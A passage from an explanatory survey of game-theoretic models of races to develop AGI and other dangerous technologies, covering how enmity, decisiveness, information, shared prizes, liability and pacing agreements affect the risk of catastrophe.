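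This is a promise to leave the race, not to share a prize. It could be very effective in the public-information version of the 2013 model, because if the second of two teams would never try to overtake, the leader could choose total safety however hostile the teams were. But OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the charter did not oblige any rival to do the same.

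OpenAI capped investors' returns when it set up a for-profit company in 2019. The first group of investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The company replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025. The cap limited what investors could gain from a decisive win but did not entitle losing competitors to anything.

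Supporters of the windfall clause also began to study how it would work under the laws of different countries. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* describes a planned series of these studies, which was shelved in 2023 because of other research commitments.

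## Races between rival states, 2022 to 2024

No court can reliably make a powerful state keep a promise to share its winnings, as courts sometimes can with a company. Three papers co-written by the political scientist Robert Trager examine how rival states would behave in a race for a dangerous technology, and whether they could restrain each other without a higher authority. In all three, one side's accident harms both.

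### Deploying now or waiting

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at stage 1, 2 or 3. A period of the race goes as follows:

1. Both states see how much each of them knows.
2. At the same time, each decides whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to deploy. Its knowledge sets the upper limit.
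3. The state with the more powerful version goes first, and chance decides the order if the versions are equally powerful. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. After a harmless failure, the other state's attempt takes effect, if it made one.
4. If the race is still on, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one stage.

A state runs the greatest risk of disaster when it deploys the most powerful version it can. A state at stage 2 can instead deploy a stage 1 version, which is less likely to succeed but also less likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it better. At stage 3 the technology is safe, and the first state to get there wins. A state that waits may therefore win safely later, but its rival may win or cause a disaster first.

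The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the states' enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. Each payoff is 1 less than in the 2013 model. If the race never ended, both states would get something between the winner's payoff and the loser's.

### When the leader and the laggard deploy

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set the risk of disaster at 11% for a state that goes to its limit and 1% for a state that holds back by one stage. Knowledge has a 1% chance of advancing each period. Suppose that an attempt with a stage 1 version ends the race 14% of the time, in either victory or disaster. A state at stage 2 holds back by using this version, so it wins 13% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time. A state at stage 1 goes to its limit by using it, so it wins only 3% of the time and causes a disaster 11% of the time.

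Take two states tied at stage 2. If both wait for stage 3, each wins half the time and expects −e/2. A single cautious attempt gives a state a 14% chance of avoiding that outcome, at the cost of a 1% chance of disaster. It pays if

0.14 × e/2 > 0.01

which means an enmity above about 0.14. In general, tied states deploy early if enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt ends the race is more than twice the risk of the cautious version. Below that point both can wait for stage 3, and the race carries no danger at all.

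A laggard at stage 1 has no cautious option. If its rival is already making cautious attempts, the race will probably end before the laggard learns much, so the laggard's choice mainly affects whose attempt ends it. The laggard's expected loss from its own attempt is 0.11, due to the risk of disaster. Its expected loss from the leader's attempt is 0.13e + 0.01, where e is enmity, because the leader will probably win. The laggard therefore waits at an enmity of 0.6, when this second loss is 0.088, and deploys at 0.9, when it is 0.127.

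Following the rules of the model through to the end of the race gives these results:

| | Enmity of 0.6 | Enmity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| What the laggard does | Waits | Deploys |
| Chance of disaster with one state behind | 7% | 41% |
| Chance of disaster with the states tied | 7% | 7% |

The hostile laggard deploys even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. It does so because it would otherwise almost certainly lose, which it considers nearly as bad as a disaster. If it caught up, it could make the same attempt with a 1% risk of disaster, so a close race is much safer here than an uneven one. When the states are less hostile, Stafford and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up, though at these settings the risk rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

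The effect of enmity also depends on how capable the laggard is. In this example, the laggard deploys once enmity passes about 0.8. If its attempts won only 1% of the time instead of 3%, with the same risk of disaster, it would hold back until enmity reached about 0.94. An even weaker laggard would not deploy at any level of enmity. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that has some chance of winning now but is too far behind to expect to win later. Its recklessness can also lead the leader to take more risks, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster.

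Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries might do about such a race. Helping the laggard catch up could make it more careful, and helping the leader pull further ahead could make the laggard give up. They caution against treating either as a general rule and suggest building trust may work better. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model, whereas narrowing the gap can raise or lower it.

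When the model has several equilibria, these results describe the safest one, so real states might do worse. The results also hold in versions with more than two states, and in a version where a disaster harms only the state that causes it. In that last version, the leader has no need to prevent its rival's accidents, but both states still want to win.

### Safety improvements that backfire

In the same model, making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. States that were holding back a powerful version may deploy it once it becomes somewhat safer. Their example has an enmity of 0.3, faster technical progress and a 5% risk for cautious versions, with one state starting at stage 2 and the other at stage 1. The table shows what happens as the most powerful versions become safer.

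| Risk of a state's most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait unless the laggard catches up, then both deploy cautious versions | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a cautious version and the laggard waits, but both go to their limits if tied | 9% |
| 16% | Both always go to their limits | 17% |
| 6% | Both always go to their limits | 6% |

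Cutting the risk of a single deployment from 22% to 16% makes disaster more than four times as likely overall. Further cuts make disaster less likely, because the states are already taking every risk they can, but even at 6% it is more likely than it was at 22%.

Safety improvements are more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because friendlier states show more restraint, which they may abandon if the technology becomes safer. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most powerful versions, in which case making those versions safer can only help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. To follow this advice, researchers would have to know which versions states were already willing to deploy.

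### Decisiveness as a cause of risk

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager relax this assumption in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, which appeared online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024. They keep the other rules for two states, so each state's score is still its capability minus its safety, but the state with the lower score can now get lucky. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

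e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

This is Hirshleifer's difference form, where m is the decisiveness and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m is 5, 73% when m is 10 and more than 99% when m is 50.

Suppose that two states know they are equally capable, and both choose a safety level of s. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. The gain and the loss then work as in the 2013 model's no-information case, so the gain is mεes/4, where e is again enmity, and the loss is ε/2. Setting the two equal gives

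s = 2/(em)

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling either decisiveness or enmity therefore halves the safety of evenly matched rivals. If neither state can gain much by cutting corners, because m is no more than 2/e, both choose total safety.

When one state is ahead, each has its own version of this condition. Solving the two together for an enmity of 0.9 gives the following chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Highest score always wins |
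|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 45% | 33% |

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, but the bottom row is an exception. A leader with a large advantage can be careful if it is certain to win. At a decisiveness of 10, it still has some reason to worry about an upset, and when one happens, the winner is a laggard that took few precautions.

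Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capabilities, or no one's, any risk above zero rises as the race becomes more decisive. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of the public case, the risk rises sharply at first, then declines slightly once decisiveness (m) exceeds 20.

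They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, when extra effort reliably brings progress. A race could therefore become more dangerous as the technology gets closer, even if the states' hostility and capabilities stay the same. Unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress might have a similar effect, because states act on what they believe about the race.

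The 2023 paper also considers states that fear disaster to different degrees. A state that fears it less takes fewer precautions, and its rival responds by taking fewer too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disaster more than autocracies, so a democracy would be less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They base this on evidence that democracies try harder to avoid military casualties, but this caution may not extend to accidents with a new technology.

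### What states learn about their rivals

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2013 that knowing more about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning a rival's capability can make a race either more or less dangerous. If the states discover a wide gap, the laggard has little hope of winning by cutting corners, and the leader can be more careful. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. When the race is less decisive, the reduction in danger outweighs the increase on average, and public information is less risky than private information. When the race is highly decisive, public information can be riskier.

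The main example has an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability, μ, of 1.44. At these values, the 2013 formulas give a 49% risk with both private and public information. When luck is added, private information is more dangerous if decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous at the higher values charted. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 higher wins about 95% of the time.

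The difference comes mainly from the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, two equally capable states that know each other's strength take no precautions, because even the smallest cut in safety turns a tie into a certain victory. When luck also affects who wins, a small cut brings only a small advantage. At an enmity of 0.9, evenly matched states choose 22% safety if m is 10 and 44% if m is 5.

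Under private information, weak states take few precautions, as in the 2013 model. A little luck does not change their position much, so their safety rises more slowly as decisiveness falls.

A race in which neither state knows any capabilities, including its own, is still at least as safe as one with private information. In the same example, the risk without this knowledge is 1% at a decisiveness of 5, 11% at 10 and 20% when the highest score always wins. States can't easily choose this condition because they usually know something about their own laboratories. Their practical choice is whether to reveal what they know, and Emery-Xu and colleagues favour disclosure when the outcome of research is still uncertain.

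That advice assumes both states know how decisive the race is. If one state believed a small lead would guarantee victory, it could cut corners on learning that the two were close, even if the race depended heavily on luck. The 2023 model also fixes in advance what each state knows, whereas real states can bluff, spy and choose what to disclose.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their account of information with four cases from the Cold War:

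| Gap between the states | Capabilities private | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Space race: high risk |
| Large | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case only partly fits the theory. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind can't explain most of this expansion, because it came after the United States knew it was ahead.

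The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme and launch a satellite less than four months later. This supports the claim that a visible, narrow gap can intensify competition. It offers little evidence about shared catastrophe, because a failed satellite launch does not endanger the rival. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, but it was not close behind a leader in the model's sense, because the superpowers already had large arsenals.

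The main example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Its spending on the project then rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944, and in 1945 it tested a bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a case in which growing certainty made the race more decisive and more dangerous. However, the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased spending anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues add in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, when the race was no longer close.

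The four cases show that states have faced choices like those in the models. The cases don't test the models' predictions, because the researchers chose examples that fit the models and did not measure how much safety each state gave up.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

States in the two models above can't make agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing some of its technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

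In one model, two states build up knowledge of AI over many periods. Each advance brings ordinary economic and military benefits, and any advance at the frontier could be a transformative breakthrough that ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. At the end of each period, the leading state can give some of its knowledge to the other.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Accidents become less frequent because only one state is trying anything new. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on.

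#### A worked case

Stafford and Trager work through an example in which each advance is worth 0.9 per period to a state that alone has it, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and produces an advance 40% of the time. Each new advance has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4, a prize spread of 5. In each period that a state does research, the resulting accidents lower each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. Both states value a payoff 5% less for each period it is delayed.

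| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 advance | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 advances | Accepts the pact | Shares | Pact |
| 3 or more advances | Would accept the pact | Prefers not to share | Race |

Sharing an advance lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period. The leader accepts this loss when the laggard might otherwise overtake it, but not when the laggard is far behind. The laggard prefers the pact when it is far behind, because when it is close it would give up a better chance of winning. Both prefer the pact only at a gap of two advances.

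If the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, the prize spread falls from 5 to 2. The laggard would then accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never share, because losing the race would no longer be bad enough to justify it. A larger prize spread gives teams more reason to take risks in the earlier models, but here it can also make a pact possible by giving the leader more reason to keep its rival out of the race.

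When the benefits from ordinary advances are small, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts the pact or drops out of the race without one. When these benefits are larger, the laggard keeps doing research even if it has almost no chance of reaching the breakthrough first, and a pact may work only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. When they are larger still, no pact is possible, whatever the gap, because both states gain too much from advances they don't share.

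#### Payments and cheating

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but its technical lead would keep growing. Once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might start racing sooner, and the agreement could fail before it took effect. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. Payments still work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing knowledge does not.

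Neither side needs to see everything the other does. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact may survive when the breakthrough is probably far away or accidents are costly, because cheating then brings little benefit. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can instead promise to share one advance at regular intervals. This is less stable, because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that stops sharing has run out of discoveries or is cheating.

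States that can observe each other over time can therefore use that information to make their own restraint conditional on the other's. This was not possible in the 2013 model, where each team made a single choice. Stafford and Trager also argue that the danger in that model came from teams knowing exactly what they had to do to win, which is not yet true of transformative AI.

States in the model don't choose how safely to develop the technology, so it shows how a pact could reduce the number of states taking risks but not how careful the remaining state would be. It also counts only the welfare of the two states. Stafford and Trager note that a complete ban might be better for the world if the technology were dangerous enough.

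#### The nuclear bargain

Their historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but many countries objected that it would give them nothing in return. The two superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

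Stafford and Trager see the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a pact at a middle distance. Several countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were not so close that they would refuse civilian help. The evidence on whether this help prevented proliferation is mixed. Some studies they cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, while another finds that the prospect of assistance persuaded countries to join the treaty. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade when ratifying it. Some countries also gave up weapons partly because an ally promised to defend them.

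The superpowers already had nuclear weapons when they offered to share civilian technology. Under the AI pact, the leader would have to share useful knowledge before it was sure of winning, and the laggard would have to let its rival reach the breakthrough first.

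## Whether the danger of catastrophe restrains the race, 2025 to 2026

Models from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether greater danger gives teams more reason to hold back in a race that could destroy them both. A small game shows that the answer also affects how much a shared prize can achieve.

Two teams each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each receives 4.5. A team that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and two racing teams have equal chances of winning. The loser's share of the prize is fixed in advance, and a catastrophe leaves both teams with nothing. Suppose the danger is either low, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if one team races and 20% if both do, or high, with chances of 65% and 88%. These numbers are only an illustration. The table shows a team's average payoff from each choice.

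| Danger | Winner and loser receive | Racing, if the rival holds back | Holding back, if the rival holds back | Racing, if the rival races | Holding back, if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 and 0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Low | 8 and 2 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| High | 10 and 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| High | 8 and 2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

When the danger is low, each team does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and giving the loser a prize of 2 doesn't end it. A team still has a reason to race against a restrained rival unless the winner's and loser's prizes are equal.

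When the danger is high and the prize is winner-take-all, each team does best by matching its rival, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. This is a coordination game often called a stag hunt. If the prizes are 8 and 2 instead, each team does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

A shared prize reduces what a team gains by racing alone, and it also gives a restrained team something to lose by joining a race that its rival has started. In the high-danger game, the restrained team has a 35% chance of surviving to collect its payoff of 2 if it holds back, but only a 12% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it races too. Under a winner-take-all prize, a team that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium unless a race is certain to end in catastrophe.

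### The case that danger restrains

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage and states put their own survival first, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end with nobody in control of the technology. It could also undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each would cooperate if it could rely on the other to do the same.

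*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, analyses a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by giving less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country succeeds and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B for adopting the technology later. AGI from an accelerated programme is riskier than AGI from a baseline one.

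For illustration, suppose that a country that accelerates alone always finishes first, that countries making the same choice have equal chances, and that accelerated AGI costs each country c on average. Two baseline countries expect (A + B)/2 each. A country that accelerates alone gets A − c. It gains nothing from doing so if

c ≥ (A − B)/2

so mutual restraint is an equilibrium once the cost of the danger reaches half the prize spread. If A is 10 and B is 2, that cost is 4. At a cost of 3, accelerating alone would pay 7 and restraint 6. At a cost of 5, accelerating alone would pay only 5.

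In this simplified version, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the cost c is. A country whose rival accelerates will suffer c anyway, so it gets B for certain if it holds back and an even chance of A if it accelerates. This agrees with the main result of Abraham and colleagues, who find that countries may still accelerate when the perceived costs exceed the first-mover advantage, although cooperation becomes more stable. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries build coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the risks. A country that sees the danger has little reason to hold back if it thinks its rival doesn't see it.

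*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

#### How much danger is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how likely a catastrophe has to be. Take the value of winning as 1. Losing is worth −1, because the winner takes from the loser, and a catastrophe is worth −d. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone wins if it keeps control of its AI and causes a catastrophe with probability p if it doesn't, so it can expect

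(1 − p) − pd

This is below zero, and a pause is an equilibrium, when

p > 1/(1 + d)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a state can build a bomb without using it, while building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that held back would then be unable to retaliate, so he thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. The essay's formula supports his figure only for someone who thinks doom is at most as bad as victory is good. Katja Grace, who has long questioned the arms-race comparison, makes the related argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish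 competitor.

The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable. But the threshold depends on how much the people in charge want to win. One reader commented that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Such a leader would value winning more, and would hold back only if the chance of catastrophe were higher.

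The payoff for losing doesn't appear in the threshold, and the essay infers that fear of losing can't turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. It can still make a pause harder to reach, because it affects how much each side must trust the other. Racing against a rival that also races is better than holding back by (1 − p) times half the prize spread. Racing against a rival that holds back is worse than joining it in a pause by pd − (1 − p). A side should hold back if its confidence in its rival is high enough to outweigh the first amount with the second. When a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the confidence it needs is:

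| Chance of catastrophe | If losing is worth −1 | If losing is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 69% |
| 20% | 44% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% | 6% |

Just above the 10% threshold, each side must be almost certain that the other will keep its word. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, doubts that any treaty could provide this assurance, because a state could break out too easily and a lead of a few months might be permanent. The essay accepts that verification is the hard part. A guarantee that the loser will keep what it has would reduce the trust required without changing the threshold.

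The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In a comment, its author adds that if the loser's AI could cause one too, a pause could be the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks. If each side's AI has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, a side whose rival is racing lowers the total danger by holding back, and it prefers to hold back when p is above 1/d. When d is 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and a coordination game only between 10% and about 11%. Above about 11%, neither side would race even if it expected the other to.

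### The case that shared danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model he first presented in 2025. In the model, two states are already racing, and each must decide when to deploy AGI. This is a preemption game, in which waiting risks letting a rival go first. Economists had used such games to study investments that might fail, but a firm could lose no more than it had invested. Tan adds a catastrophe that harms both sides.

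Let V be the value of a successful AGI and π the chance that it is aligned, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A misaligned AGI costs each state D. The state that deploys, called the leader, also pays an investment cost of I. The follower receives a fixed share q of the value if the AGI works. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − q)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: qπV − (1 − π)D

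A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves

(1 − 2q)πV > I

The value at which states begin to deploy is therefore

V = I/((1 − 2q)π)

which doesn't depend on D. However terrible the catastrophe, it gives neither state a reason to let its rival go first, because the follower would suffer it too. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The cost of war then appears only in the payoff for attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive.

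#### The suicide region

A state that considered only its own costs and benefits, with no rival to fear, would deploy if the leader's payoff were above zero. That requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − q)π)

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If I is 10, D is 100, π is 80% and the follower gets nothing, states begin to deploy at a value of 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only above 37.5. At a value of 25, the leader expects to lose 10, but it deploys because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival did.

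A planner who cared about both states would count the damage twice and wait until V reached

(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

or 62.5 in the example. The next table shows how the thresholds change with the cost of a catastrophe when the other numbers stay the same. Its last column gives the follower's share that would make the states wait as long as the planner.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | States begin to deploy at | Leader breaks even at | Planner would deploy at | Follower's share needed |
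|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 14% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 | 49% |

Greater danger therefore widens the suicide region without delaying deployment, while better alignment narrows it. If π rose to 90% with the cost of catastrophe still at 100, the region would shrink from between 12.5 and 37.5 to between about 11 and 22. The lower threshold would fall slightly because seizing AGI first is worth more when the AGI is more likely to work.

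The danger of catastrophe can speed the race up if each state believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75% chance. Each then sees an extra benefit in going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals the 5-point difference multiplied by D, or 5, and it leads each state to deploy once AGI is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. If each rated its rival's at 70%, it would deploy however little AGI was worth. Both states can hold such a belief, although at most one can be right, and the belief has more effect the worse they think a catastrophe would be.

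For the same reason, Tan expects little from a warning shot, a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI can be. He assumes it would raise the states' estimates of D, which would leave their threshold unchanged or, if each trusts its own safety work more, lower it. But a disaster might also persuade them that alignment is less likely to succeed. If their estimate of π fell from 80% to 40%, they would wait until the value of AGI reached 25 instead of 12.5.

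#### Restraint inside the suicide region

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that haven't yet begun to race, while the states in his model assume their rival is accelerating. He therefore compares the payoffs from leading and following, neither of which is what a state would get if both held back.

Adding that option to his example makes the two results compatible. Suppose that both states get 0 if neither ever deploys, and that if both try to deploy, chance decides which goes first. At a value of 25, deploying alone yields −10, worse than the 0 from a mutual pause. If the rival is going to deploy, trying to deploy yields −15 on average, better than the −20 from waiting. Each state does best by matching the other. The full set of outcomes is:

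| Value of AGI | The game between the states |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Neither state deploys |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Coordination game: both deploying and both waiting are equilibria |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | Prisoner's dilemma: both deploy, though both would prefer a pause |
| Above 62.5 | Both states gain on average from deployment |

The suicide region is the range in which a mutual pause would be stable. If AGI is worth 50, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and a coordination game when each would lose 1,000. Greater danger can therefore make a pause possible, as Abraham and colleagues argue, but it does not stop a state that is sure its rival will deploy, as Tan points out. The pause might not last, because the value of AGI grows over time in Tan's model and could rise out of the region before safety research catches up.

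#### Liability and prize sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, and proposes changing the payoffs instead. One method is to make the leader liable for an extra amount K if its AGI is misaligned. The follower doesn't pay K, so it doesn't cancel. With a winner-take-all prize, the states then begin to deploy at

V = (I + (1 − π)K)/π

This matches the planner's threshold when K is 2D, or 200 in the example. A smaller liability would still delay deployment. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive.

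No court could collect the money after an extinction, so he would make the leader deposit it in advance. The leader would forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his equation, by contrast, the leader pays only if the AGI is misaligned. Because the forfeit does not depend on misalignment, it can be much smaller. In the example, it would have to be 40, the expected damage to both states, instead of 200. He warns that a state might still accept losing its deposit in exchange for total dominance.

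The other method is to share the prize, for which Tan suggests a windfall clause. Raising q makes following more attractive and leading less so. To find the share that makes the states wait as long as the planner, set the two thresholds equal:

I/(1 − 2q) = I + 2(1 − π)D

and solve for q:

q = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

In the example, the required share is 20/50, or 40%. The same share eliminates the suicide region, because a state that is indifferent between leading and following then expects zero from either. The required share rises towards half as the danger grows, and with an equal split no state would give up anything to go first. Tan favours sharing more than the formula requires, since nobody knows the true values of π and D, and he considers a delay less harmful than a catastrophe.

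He also recommends combining shares with monitoring. If inspectors show that a rival is years from deployment, the leader can wait to deploy its own AGI until doing so is worth the risk. Near the end of the race, the same information could make a laggard deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A guaranteed share would give the laggard a reason to let the leader finish.

#### A voluntary alternative

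Liability and prize sharing both need someone with power over the racing states. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a regulator that laboratories would use voluntarily. The regulator would arrange deals between laboratories to share computing power, data and discoveries, and charge a fee for each deal. Such deals speed up development, so the fee would equal the expected damage from the extra speed. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. The money would pay for alignment research, and laboratories that tried to avoid the fee would lose access to later deals.

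As alignment improved, the value at which the leader breaks even would fall until the suicide region closed. The mechanism would make racing less dangerous without slowing it. Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time if deals continue at a steady rate and little of the funded research also advances capabilities. If too much of it does, more deals make matters worse.

The proof also assumes that the follower gets some share of the prize. By his formula, with an investment of 10, a catastrophe cost of 100 and a 10% share, the region closes once the chance of alignment reaches 98.75%. With a 1% share, that chance must reach 99.9%, and with a winner-take-all prize the region remains open as long as there is any danger.

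### Firms that can change their speed

In Tan's model, deployment is a single irreversible act. Fudenberg and Koh instead study firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and so can respond to each other. They wrote their paper in September 2026, after Amodei called for AI companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing capability research until safety research catches up. They ask under what conditions profit-seeking firms could do this without government intervention.

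#### Profits and danger

Each of their two firms develops at a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total development it has done. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If a firm's capability is x and its rival's is y, the firm earns profits at a rate of

e^(αx − βy)

where e is the mathematical constant. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both firms' profits rise if they advance together. Profits end forever if there is a disaster, and firms discount future profits at a rate r.

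Once the more capable firm passes the safety threshold, the yearly risk of disaster stays the same or rises as that firm gets further ahead, and the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing risk as an effective hazard, h. This is the constant yearly risk that would make endless racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk. If R is the value of that race divided by current profits, then

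h = 1/R − (r − α + β)

When the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, h is simply that risk.

#### Racing, pacing or either

The two cutoffs in the model come from comparing the danger with the growth that a firm gives up. Two firms that race see their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both instead keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without danger. Joint pacing is better for both when

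h > (1 − g)(α − β)

If the rival races regardless, a leader that slows down gives up more, because its own growth falls while its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. It gains from slowing down at the safety threshold only when

h > (1 − g)α

Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as capability can. The cutoffs are then yearly risks of 5% and 10%:

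- Below 5%, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races forever does at least as well as in a joint race, whatever its rival does, and that is better than pacing.
- From 5% to 10%, both are equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects its rival to do the same once they are level.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did, because a period of safety is worth more than the part of its lead that it loses.

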